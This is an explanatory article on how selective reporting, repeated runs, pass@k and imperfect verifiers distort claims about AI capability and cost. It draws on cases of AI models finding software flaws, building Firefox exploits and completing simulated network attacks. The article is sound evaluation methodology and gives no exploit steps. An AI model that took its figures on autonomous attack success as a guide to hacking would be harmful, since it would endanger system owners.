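# Selective reporting and search effects in AI capability and cost claims

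## What a reported success leaves out

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 a single run of the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. That run cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost under $20,000.

Selective reporting means publishing only some of an inquiry's results. A search effect is the change in a result that comes from trying many times and keeping the best. The two often occur together in accounts of what AI systems can do. Developers, customers and governments judge these systems largely by their successes, such as a solved problem or a top score, but how much a success shows depends on how many failures came with it. The search for software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use to crash or take over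 a machine) is a clear example, because an organisation can start thousands of runs on the same code and may need only one to succeed.

### One search and its several prices

Suppose an AI system that searches a program for a flaw succeeds in 2% of its runs, each run costs $50, and its owner runs it 100 times. The chance of at least one success is about 87% (1 − 0.98^100). On average two runs succeed, so the expected cost per success is half the $5,000 total, or $2,500. The owner could still publish one successful run with its own price and write "solved for $50". That would be accurate, but a reader who took $50 as the expected cost of finding such a flaw would underestimate it by a factor of fifty.

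Such campaigns average two successes, but about 27% end with exactly one and 32% with three or more. An owner with one success has paid $5,000 for it, and an owner with three has paid about $1,667 for each, although both used the same system in the same way. Someone who learns only that a flaw was found cannot distinguish these cases from each other or from a system that succeeds nine times in ten.

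A run, or attempt, is one execution of an AI system on a task, and a campaign is all the runs of one search, successful or not. The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools and memory. A version is one of several models or configurations that a developer tests before choosing which to publish. The verifier is whatever determines whether an output counts as a success, and it may be a crash detector, a proof checker, another model or a person. The success rate, p, is the share of runs that succeed. The denominator is the number of runs, versions or targets from which a reported success came, which is 100 runs in the invented case.

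These terms vary between sources. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls a run a "trial", a verifier a "grader" and a scaffold an "agent harness". It also points out that a test of an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps using tools) measures the model and its scaffold together. Every success rate, including the 2% in the invented case, therefore describes both and could change if either did.

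### Why identical input gives different results

None of this would arise if a model always gave the same output for the same input, because a hundred runs would give the same result as one.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favours likelier tokens. At temperature 0 the software always picks the likeliest token, which should remove the randomness.

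A language model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to how busy the server is. A server groups many users' requests into batches, and the size of a batch depends on the traffic at that moment. Batch size can change the order in which the chip adds up long lists of numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total, which can be enough to change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. The company sent one model the same request for an account of the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". When the engineers fixed the order of the additions,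 all 1,000 responses were identical, but the software ran more slowly.

Such a difference is harmless in a short answer, but an agent builds each step on the ones before it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds ten times each, at two temperature settings, on the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Runs on the same task usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different solution strategies. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of the ten runs was used, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reliably reduce this variation.

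Variation between runs also depends on the model. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a comparison of agents that diagnose the causes of faults in computer systems, reports that the agent Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three passes on a weaker model. Across the methods tested, 32% to 36% of cases on that model were right in some passes and wrong in others, compared with 7% to 8% on a stronger model. Better models may therefore make the number of runs behind a reported success less important for tasks within their reach. It remains important for tasks at the edge of what a model can do, which tend to make news and on which most runs still fail.

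### Real finds and lucky scores

Keeping the best of many attempts can have two quite different consequences, which people often confuse.

If one of the 100 runs in the invented case turns up a flaw and the verifier is sound, the flaw is real, however many other runs failed. Anyone can trigger it again, and the program's maintainers can fix it. But if the owner leaves out the failed runs, readers are likely to underestimate what the search cost and overestimate how often the system would succeed if someone used it again. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and scheduling problems, has a small real example. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro made three runs at each of 32 easy tasks. It solved 18 of them at least once (56.3%) and 7 of them every time (21.9%), with a mean success rate of 39.6%. If the benchmark's checker is right, all 18 solutions are valid, but 56.3% is not the chance of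 success in a single run.

Choosing the version with the highest score can also mean choosing the luckiest one. Suppose a developer gives a 100-question test to 20 versions, each of which would get half of all such questions right in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 59 by chance alone. That version is no better than the rest, and on a fresh set of questions it should score about 50 again. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) ranked models on half the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks, then scored them again on the other half. The top-ranked entry's two scores differed by 2.38 percentage points on average. Scores on half a benchmark are noisier than scores on the whole, and for the full SWE-bench Verified they estimate that luck adds 0.9 points to the leading score. That error is small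 for someone choosing a model but large for someone claiming a record, because the median rise in that benchmark's top score in 2025 was 0.8 points.

A retest separates the two effects if it tests the right thing. The input that crashed the program will crash it again, which confirms the find, but the AI system will still fail in 98 out of 100 new runs on the same program, so the find doesn't show that the system is reliable. A lucky score reflects no real result that a retest could confirm. Many claims involve both effects. A developer who picks the best of several versions that really do differ gets a better version, but also a score that overstates how good it is. When the verifier makes mistakes, a long search collects false finds along with true ones.

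### Where selection enters

A developer can select among versions of a model as well as among runs. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private versions that Meta tested in a single month before it released its Llama 4 models. Meta tested them on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The site's rules did not require Meta to publish every score.

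A success rate depends on which targets the system tried. In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws and had it pick out those that looked exploitable. It picked 40 and succeeded with more than half of them. That demonstrated success on more than a fifth of the original 100, but the experiment didn't show how the system would have done on the other 60. The researchers then described in detail the two successes that they thought best showed the model's abilities. Published examples are usually chosen this way, so a reader who takes them as typical will overrate the system even if every example is genuine.

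Settings are easy to overlook. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved an average of 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0, over ten passes at each setting. The gap is far larger than the noise, so choosing the better setting is sound engineering. But an author who quotes the 31.4% without the temperature leaves out information that a user needs to get the same result.

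These choices can combine. An owner might try several prompts on several programs with several versions, keep the combination that worked, and count only the runs made with it. The published denominator would be accurate for that combination but far too small for the whole search.

None of this requires deceit. Someone who reports a flaw to a program's maintainers describes the flaw, since an account of 98 failed runs would not help them fix it. Security researchers also have to withhold details until a fix is released. When Anthropic published its account of Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Private testing also has legitimate uses, as Singh and colleagues grant. A developer may want to try out a model before it is ready for release.

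Some sources voluntarily report how many attempts they made. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, tested OpenAI's model o3 on flaws he had already found in a file-sharing component of Linux. In a passage of his post quoted by the forum user drspod, he reports the results of 100 runs on one of these flaws: 8 found it, 66 reported no flaw and 28 were false reports. (The counts add up to 102, so one of them must be slightly off or some runs count twice.) This is a real counterpart to the invented case, with a success rate of 8% instead of 2%. If Heelan had published only one of the eight successful runs, his readers would have had the impression that o3 recognises a subtle flaw when it is given the code.

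Companies have done the same on a larger scale. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left* (2026) reports that the security firm Forescout started from 362 initial findings in ten networking components, had 312 left after removing duplicates, and confirmed 99. Forescout also disclosed that its system rediscovered only 33 of the 82 known flaws used for comparison. Cybernews's *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* reports that OpenAI published the whole model bill for a search of the Linux kernel, about $1.21 million, and divided it by the 948 working exploits the search produced, or roughly $1,279 each. Because that average covers the whole search, readers can compare it with other prices more meaningfully than they could the price of one lucky run.

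### The file drawer

Publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more readily than studies without them, is an older form of this problem. A 2009 review by Hopewell and colleagues, quoted on the University of Texas' *COMMON MISTEAKS* page, found that clinical trials with positive findings are published more often and sooner. *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, a 1979 paper by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, gave the problem its best-known name. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If many teams look for an effect that does not exist, about 5% of them will therefore get a significant result anyway. In the extreme case that Rosenthal described, the journals contain only those 5%, while the other 95% of studies remain in file drawers.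 Because he could not see the unpublished studies, he proposed calculating how many unpublished null results it would take to overturn a published conclusion.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies the idea to AI evaluation with the example of a team that runs three studies of an AI system and publishes only the one with a positive result. Leaving failed runs out of a report on a search is closely similar, with one difference. An unpublished null study is evidence against the effect itself, whereas a failed run only lowers the system's success rate and adds to the cost, and is not evidence against a flaw that another run has found and confirmed.

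Whole campaigns can also go unpublished, and then the published cost per success is too low even if every published report is complete. Suppose many teams each make 100 runs at $50 per run, this time with a system that succeeds in only 0.2% of runs. About 18% of the teams get at least one success and publish all their results, including failures and costs, while the rest publish nothing. The published reports together give a cost of about $4,500 per success, but the cost across all the teams is $25,000. With the original 2% success rate, the published figure would be much closer to the true one, at about $2,170 instead of $2,500, because only 13% of campaigns would have no successes.

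## Repeated attempts at one task

The invented search with a success rate of 2% had an 87% chance of at least one find in 100 runs. That number comes from a short formula. A run that succeeds with probability p fails with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds of the next, the probability that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one succeeds, which gives

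pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each run has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten runs (pass@10) is only 18%, and reaching a 95% chance takes 149 runs. More runs raise pass@k, but the success rate of each run stays at 2%.

### Estimating pass@k from a test

A tester does not know p and has to estimate it by making n runs at a task and counting the c runs that succeed. The obvious method is to put c/n into the formula in place of p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this naive estimate is biased. They were measuring Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing computer programs, and used a different estimator:

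1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The bottom of the fraction counts every possible group of k runs from the n, and the top counts the groups that contain only failures. The formula gives the share of groups with at least one success.

Suppose three of ten runs succeed and the tester wants pass@5. There are 252 ways to pick five runs from ten, and 21 ways to pick five from the seven failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. The naive formula gives 1 − 0.7^5, or 0.832. It amounts to putting each run back in the pool after drawing it, so one failed run can count several times in the same group of five.

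A smaller case shows why the naive formula underestimates pass@k on average. If a system solves a task half the time, its true pass@2 is 75%. If many testers each run it twice, a quarter see no success, half see one and a quarter see two. The naive formula gives these groups 0%, 75% and 100%, for an average of 62.5% across all testers. The estimator that Chen and colleagues used gives 0%, 100% and 100%, for the correct average of 75%. Because pass@k rises steeply when p is small and flattens as p grows, an unlucky count lowers the naive estimate by more than an equally lucky count raises it.

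An estimator can be right on average but far off in a single test. If three of ten runs succeed, every group of eight includes a success, so the estimate of pass@8 is 100%. But a system with a true success rate of 10% can get this result by luck, and it would succeed at least once in eight new runs only 57% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) therefore gives two conditions for the estimator: the runs must be independent draws from the model, and n must be reasonably large relative to k. Chen and colleagues made 200 runs per problem and estimated pass@k only up to k = 100. *Beyond Pass@k* also criticises using the number of test cases for a single program as n. Those test cases all check the same attempt, so they cannot show what further attempts would achieve.

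### Averages over unlike tasks

Benchmark scores are averages over many tasks, and the formula does not work on averages. Suppose a system solves one task in 50% of runs and never solves another. Its mean success rate is 25%, for which the formula gives a pass@10 of 94%. But ten runs will almost certainly solve the first task and will never solve the second, so the actual average pass@10 is just under 50%.

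Assuming that all problems are equally hard also leads to errors on real benchmarks. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one run each. If every problem had been equally hard, 100 runs per problem would have solved practically all of them, but Chen and colleagues report 70.2%. Three of the problems they print had success rates of 90%, 17% and 0.5%. With 100 runs each, Codex would be almost certain to solve the two easier ones but would have a 39% chance of solving the hardest.

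The error also works in the opposite direction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 39.6% over three runs on the easy tasks in ORAgentBench. If those tasks had been equally difficult for it, it would have solved about 78% of them at least once and 6% every time. It actually solved 56.3% at least once and 21.9% every time. When tasks differ in difficulty, a system solves fewer tasks at least once, and more tasks every time, than it would with the same average on equally difficult tasks. A tester therefore has to compute pass@k for each task separately and then average the results.

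### How success grows with more runs

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used far more repeated attempts, up to 10,000 per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults to repair, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. On programming-contest problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000, a more than 300-fold increase. No model in the older Pythia family solved any of the contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts.

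These models are far weaker than those of 2026, but how their scores grew with more runs is still informative. For the Llama 3 and Gemma models, each tenfold increase in runs added roughly the same number of percentage points. The formula predicts a much faster approach to 100% on a single task. Benchmark scores rise more slowly because the first runs solve the easy tasks, leaving only tasks with very low success rates.

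Brown and colleagues also note that, with unlimited runs, any model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually solve every task. A pass@k with an enormous k therefore mostly measures the budget. At modest values of k, repetition can be a sensible way to use a cheap model. Five runs of DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks for about $11 in total, while one run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

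The best sampling temperature also depends on k. For one model in the Codex family, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, which raises the chance that at least one of them is right. A developer who reports both figures, each at its best temperature, is reporting results from two different configurations of the model.

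### When nobody can pick out the right answer

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the k answers is right, which helps a user only if something can identify that answer. Chen and colleagues describe it as picking the best of k answers with an oracle that already has the tests. They compared results with and without the oracle on Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with one run, and 77.5% with 100 runs when they used the tests to choose the answer. When they instead chose the answer to which the model had given the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%, so most of the gain from 100 runs depended on having the tests.

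Another way to choose is majority voting, where the software collects k answers and returns the most common one. This helps when the wrong answers vary, because the correct answer can then win with well under half of the votes. It fails when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer in 20% of runs, one wrong answer in 30%, and various others in the rest. Its pass@10 is 89%, but as the number of votes grows, that wrong answer becomes almost certain to win.

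Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematical word problems. Increasing the number of runs from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. When majority voting or reward models (models that score answers for quality) chose the final answer, the same increase raised the share answered correctly by at most 0.91 percentage points, from 40.50% to 41.41%. An author could therefore report either 98.44% or 41.41% from the same 10,000 runs. The higher figure is relevant to tasks with a dependable verifier, such as a proof checker, and the lower one to someone who needs a single answer and cannot check it.

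A person who relies on a system every day may care most about the probability that all k runs at a task succeed, which is p^k if the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p. A system with a 90% success rate is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten runs but has only a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten. Pass@k rises with k while the probability that all k runs succeed falls, so a developer who publishes only one of them can make the same system look dependable or erratic. Given c successes in n runs, the corresponding estimator for the all-runs probability is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of groups of k runs that contain only successes.

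### Longer runs and more runs

A tester can also use more compute by letting each run continue for longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the security company Irregular tried this on hacking exercises. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens allowed per run, so each doubling of the limit added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that it made too few runs to estimate the true success rates precisely.

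In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to software engineering, mathematics and medicine. Larger budgets helped substantially in several fields, but AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which covers the same programme of tests, reports that every model stopped improving within its usual budget on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading tokens over separate runs helped most on question-and-answer benchmarks and least on tasks where the model works step by step in a computer environment.

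A long run is not interchangeable with several short ones. "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI found that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. On that evidence, ten runs capped at 10 million tokens each would probably all fail, while a single run with the same total of 100 million might succeed. A pass@k figure therefore applies only to runs with the same limits as those in the test.

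A model can also make repeated attempts within a single run. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers per run. In one of their two conditions, the software told the model after each submission whether it was correct, and the run ended at the first correct answer. They describe this method openly, and it is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do with feedback. But a success in such a run may follow many rejected answers, which a report of "one run, one success" would leave out.

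### Unequal numbers of attempts

Suppose one system has a 10% success rate per attempt and another has 50%. If the weaker system gets 16 attempts per task and the stronger one gets only one, a table of tasks solved would show the weaker system ahead, 81% to 50%.

Published scores differ in how many attempts they allow. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index. Most use pass@1, but the appendix lists one each at pass@8, pass@12 and pass@16. Rankings within a benchmark are not distorted if every model has the same k. When k differs between benchmarks, however, scores of 80% on one and 50% on another do not show which set of tasks is easier, or which of two models is stronger.

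Unequal numbers of runs matter less when the score is an average. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 challenges and ran three other models 30 times on each. Mythos Preview succeeded in every run. The scores are average success rates, so extra runs make them more precise without pushing them up. If Anthropic had counted the challenges that each model solved at least once, the other models would have benefited from having three times as many chances at each challenge.

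A model needs only one success to be the first to complete a task, so such claims depend partly on how many attempts each model had. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range. Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten runs at the full budget of 100 million tokens, while several other models had five. A model that completes the range in 10% of runs has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs and a 41% chance in five. The average number of steps completed is a fairer comparison, and Mythos Preview also led on that measure, with 22 steps compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

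Outside the laboratory, attempts may go uncounted. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, with up to $100 million in credits, to search their own software for vulnerabilities. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 than their 2025 baseline. Either a better model or much more searching with equally capable models would produce such a rise. Epoch AI therefore considers it unclear how much better Mythos Preview made organisations at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

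### The 181 Firefox exploits

Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the web browser Firefox into working exploits, or attacks that use those flaws, only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and got partway in 29 more runs. They add in a footnote that the test left out the browser's outer defences, including its sandbox, a barrier that limits what an attacker can reach.

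Anthropic's system card, the technical report on the model, gives the number of runs behind the 181 successes, which the blog post omits. The test used 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found earlier, and Mythos Preview made five runs from each. It therefore succeeded in 181 of 250 runs, or 72.4%. Opus 4.6 had a similar number of attempts or more, so extra attempts cannot explain the difference between the models.

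However, almost all of the 181 successful runs relied on the same two flaws. Each run began with one crash category but could use any of the crashes provided. Anthropic repeated the test without those two flaws. *Firefox 147*, an outside summary of the card's charts, gives the rate of full success in the repeat test as 4.4% for Mythos Preview, 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about zero for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview still achieved at least partial control in 85.2% of runs, compared with 12.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and 7.6% for Opus 4.6. Across both tests, according to Anthropic, Mythos Preview used four distinct flaws for full exploits, and Opus 4.6 used one.

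Both readings of the result are partly right. Mythos Preview was much better at recognising the most promising flaws and turning them into exploits, and it did so consistently. But its 72.4% success rate depends heavily on two flaws that suited it. Treating the 250 runs as a random sample gives a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, but that margin applies only to repeating the same test with the same flaws. For a different browser, or the next release of Firefox, the relevant sample is the handful of flaws, and the success rate could be anywhere between the two results or outside them.

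Runs can also differ by design. When searching for unknown flaws, Carlini and colleagues asked each run to concentrate on a different file, so that they would not find the same flaw hundreds of times. Because the thousand runs on OpenBSD did not all attempt the same task, the flaw found among them does not show that a run on the right file succeeds one time in a thousand. Such a run might succeed often or hardly ever, and only repeated runs on that file would show which.

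### When one success is enough

An attacker who can try a hundred times and use whichever attempt works can be dangerous with a success rate of 2%. Hazard assessments should therefore measure the best of many attempts, since a test with few attempts or small budgets will understate the risk. AISI makes this argument about budgets, illustrating it with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. Its own runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so a hundred runs would cost about $1,000 and give a system with a 1% success rate a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

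Tests with few runs are particularly bad at showing that a system is safe. A system that succeeds at a harmful task in 5% of runs will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, yet it is almost certain to succeed at least once in a hundred runs. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 runs with no successes.

This is a good argument for reporting pass@k, but k has to be a number of attempts a real attacker could make. McFadyen and colleagues recommend looking at both ends of the range, because high budgets show what well-resourced attackers could do and low budgets show what others could do. Attackers also need to be able to recognise success and to fail without serious consequences. Someone who searches a copy of a program on a private computer can fail as often as the budget allows. On a live network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders,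 who can then block the next one. The attempts are then no longer independent, so the formula will probably overstate the attacker's chances.

This matters for AISI's results on The Last Ones, a simulated network that has no active defenders and does not penalize a model for actions that would set off an alert. AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs. The exact 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with that count, is 7% to 65%. For an attacker with five attempts at such a network, the estimator gives a 92% chance of at least one success, as worked out above, but the confidence interval implies a chance anywhere from 29% to more than 99%.

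The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 successes in 10 (interval 26% to 88%). These runs used a newer checkpoint (a later snapshot of the same model), so the results should not be combined as 9 in 20. The two counts alone also do not establish that the newer checkpoint is better. If both were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap of three or more would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's other range in 3 of 10 runs, which is better evidence of progress because no model had completed that range before. For a hazard assessment, even the lower count establishes that a model can take over a small, undefended network without human help, though ten runs are far too few to establish how often.

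### Which figure answers which question

The table shows how much the answers can differ for one system that has a 30% chance of success on each of five independent runs at a single task.

| Question | Figure to use | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Will a single run work? | Success rate (pass@1) | 30% |
| Will at least one of five runs work, if someone can recognise the success? | pass@5 | 83% |
| Will all five runs work? | p^5 | 0.2% |
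| Will the most common answer be right, if nobody can check it? | Accuracy of majority voting | Depends on how the wrong answers are spread |
| How many different problems can the system solve? | Number of distinct tasks or flaws | Needs a separate count |

If a tester publishes n and c for each task, along with the limits on each run, readers can estimate the first three figures for any k up to n. For the other two, they need the answers themselves, or at least a record of which successful answers were the same.

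## Telling true finds from false ones

On average, two of the 100 runs in the invented search find a real flaw. If the other 98 also end with a confident report of a flaw, the owner has 100 reports and doesn't know which ones to act on. The 87% chance of at least one success is useful only if the owner has a verifier that can pick out the real finds. Verifiers reject some real finds and accept some false ones.

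### Precision

Precision, the share of reported finds that are real, depends on the success rate p, the share t of true finds that the verifier accepts, and the share f of failures that it wrongly accepts. A run produces an accepted true find with probability tp and an accepted false one with probability f(1 − p), which gives

precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

Suppose the verifier accepts every true find and 5% of failures. In 100 runs it accepts the two true finds and about five of the 98 failures, so its precision is 0.02/0.069, or 29%. Precision is this low because there are 49 failures for every success. A thousand runs would give about 20 true finds and 49 false ones, so the precision would still be 29%. To raise it to 90%, the owner would need a verifier that accepts no more than about one failure in 440.

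Rejecting true finds does less harm than accepting failures. A verifier that accepted half of the true finds and none of the failures would have 100% precision, and the system's owner could make up for the lost finds by running it twice as often.

Someone who must pick a single answer faces a ceiling. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that a randomly chosen accepted output is correct after N runs. If s is the chance that the verifier accepts the output of one run, whether rightly or wrongly, then

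chance of a correct choice = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

In the example, s is 6.9%, and the chance is 15% after ten runs and 29% after 100, beyond which more runs don't raise it. With a perfect verifier, the chance would be 18% after ten runs and 87% after 100. A flawed verifier therefore lowers the chance only a little in a short search, where it seldom accepts more than one output, but a lot in a long one.

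An owner who can investigate every accepted report is better off. The verifier has reduced 100 reports to about seven, two of them real, and a slower, more expensive check can separate the real ones from the false ones.

### Programs that pass their tests but are wrong

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*, argues that the precision of a test limits how much a model can gain by retrying until an answer passes. Some researchers hoped in 2024 that this method would let weak models match strong ones. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time with one attempt, and 80% of a weak model's passing answers are right. More attempts make the weak model more likely to produce a passing answer, but that answer will still be right only 80% of the time.

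They tested the argument on HumanEval, the 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues had used for Codex, and on a similar set called MBPP. Both sets have extended versions with many more test cases. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to judge whether a program was actually correct. One problem asked for the positive numbers in a list. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so a program passed even though it also cut off everything after the decimal point. Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from a weaker model than from a stronger one. In many cases, the weaker model could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

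Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models they tested, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

Precision falls in a campaign that keeps retrying its unsolved tasks because those tasks are increasingly the hard ones, even though more runs do not change the precision on a single task. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model that uses figures from Llama 3.1 8B. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The verifier accepts every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. By the precision formula, an accepted answer is right 96% of the time on an easy task but only 37% of the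 time on a hard one. If the verifier rejects the first answer, the probability that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and a second rejection raises it to 97%. On the third attempt, an accepted answer is therefore more likely to be wrong than right.

The argument does not apply to a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. Stroebl and colleagues give proof checkers as an example. If such a verifier sometimes rejects correct answers, the user can try again.

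### Later work on imperfect verifiers

The models in that study are now old, but Iyengar's formula confirms that any verifier that accepts some wrong answers imposes a ceiling. The ceiling equals the verifier's precision, which also depends on the model's success rate. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that many studies of best-of-N nevertheless assume an accurate verifier.

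One of Iyengar's results appears to contradict the earlier study because the two measure different things. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. Across 17 models, Iyengar found that the share of wrong HumanEval programs that passed the original tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 85% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass. Precision, the share of passing programs that are right, is then 85% for the weak model and 95% for the strong one. The strong model has higher precision because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests miss a larger share of them. A developer who measures a verifier's error rate on one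 model therefore has to measure it again on the next.

A second opinion from another model helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Iyengar examined how eight language models judged answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight. Replacing one verdict with the majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges agreed less often on wrong answers. There the majority of nine raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points when choosing among 64 candidate answers.

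More runs can also improve precision indirectly if the verifier gives a score instead of a yes or no. An owner with many candidates can require a higher score, because losing some true finds no longer matters much. In Iyengar's data on software repair, accepting only patches that scored above 0.5 reduced the share of faults repaired from 32.5% to 25.1% when there was one attempt per fault, because the verifier rejected good patches and there were no others to use instead. With four or more attempts, a strict threshold worked better.

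The highest accuracy achievable with a scored verifier depends on how well its top scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Dorner et al. (2026), in *ROC-N-Reroll*, prove that accuracy depends on the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of true finds accepted against the share of failures accepted as the threshold changes. They also prove that one cannot, in general, predict results with many runs from results with few. A developer who extrapolates from a few runs may therefore promise gains that the verifier cannot deliver.

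### Heelan's experiment with o3

When Heelan tested o3 on Linux in May 2025, he was the only person who verified its findings. He gave the model about 3,300 lines of code containing a flaw he had already found, and told it what type of flaw to look for. He also urged it to report nothing rather than something false, but he had not tested whether this instruction helped.

Heelan counted 8 finds and 28 false reports in 100 runs of o3, a precision of 8/36, or 22%. Those counts and the 66 runs that reported no flaw add up to 102. If one of the three counts is too high by two, the precision is between 18% and 24%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the same flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Heelan concluded that o3 was two to three times better on this test. That conclusion is weakly supported, because two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in five.

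Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines, and it found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. But while reading the other outputs, he found a report of a similar flaw he had not known about. The flaw was real, and Linux now has a fix for it. He estimated the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1:50, or a precision of about 2%. Two real reports in 100 runs would produce that ratio, though he does not show how he calculated it.

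The search succeeded because someone who knew the code well was willing to read the reports. Some reports from the first test had correctly indicated that his own proposed repair of the known flaw was inadequate, but he noticed this only when he went back to them after the new discovery. He doubts that he would have read every report carefully enough with so many false ones among them.

A reader objected in a comment on the post that language models do not understand code and that Heelan had made the discovery himself while going through o3's false reports. Heelan replied that he cared only whether the tool was useful. He argued that it does not matter if 99% of the results are nonsense, as long as some mechanism can verify them.

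He is right in principle, but the formula shows how accurate the verifier must be. If 1% of reports are real and the verifier accepts all of them, it can accept at most about one in 890 false reports to reach 90% precision. If 10% are real, the limit is one in 81. A model whose reports are more often false therefore needs a better verifier, and for many kinds of flaw no such verifier exists.

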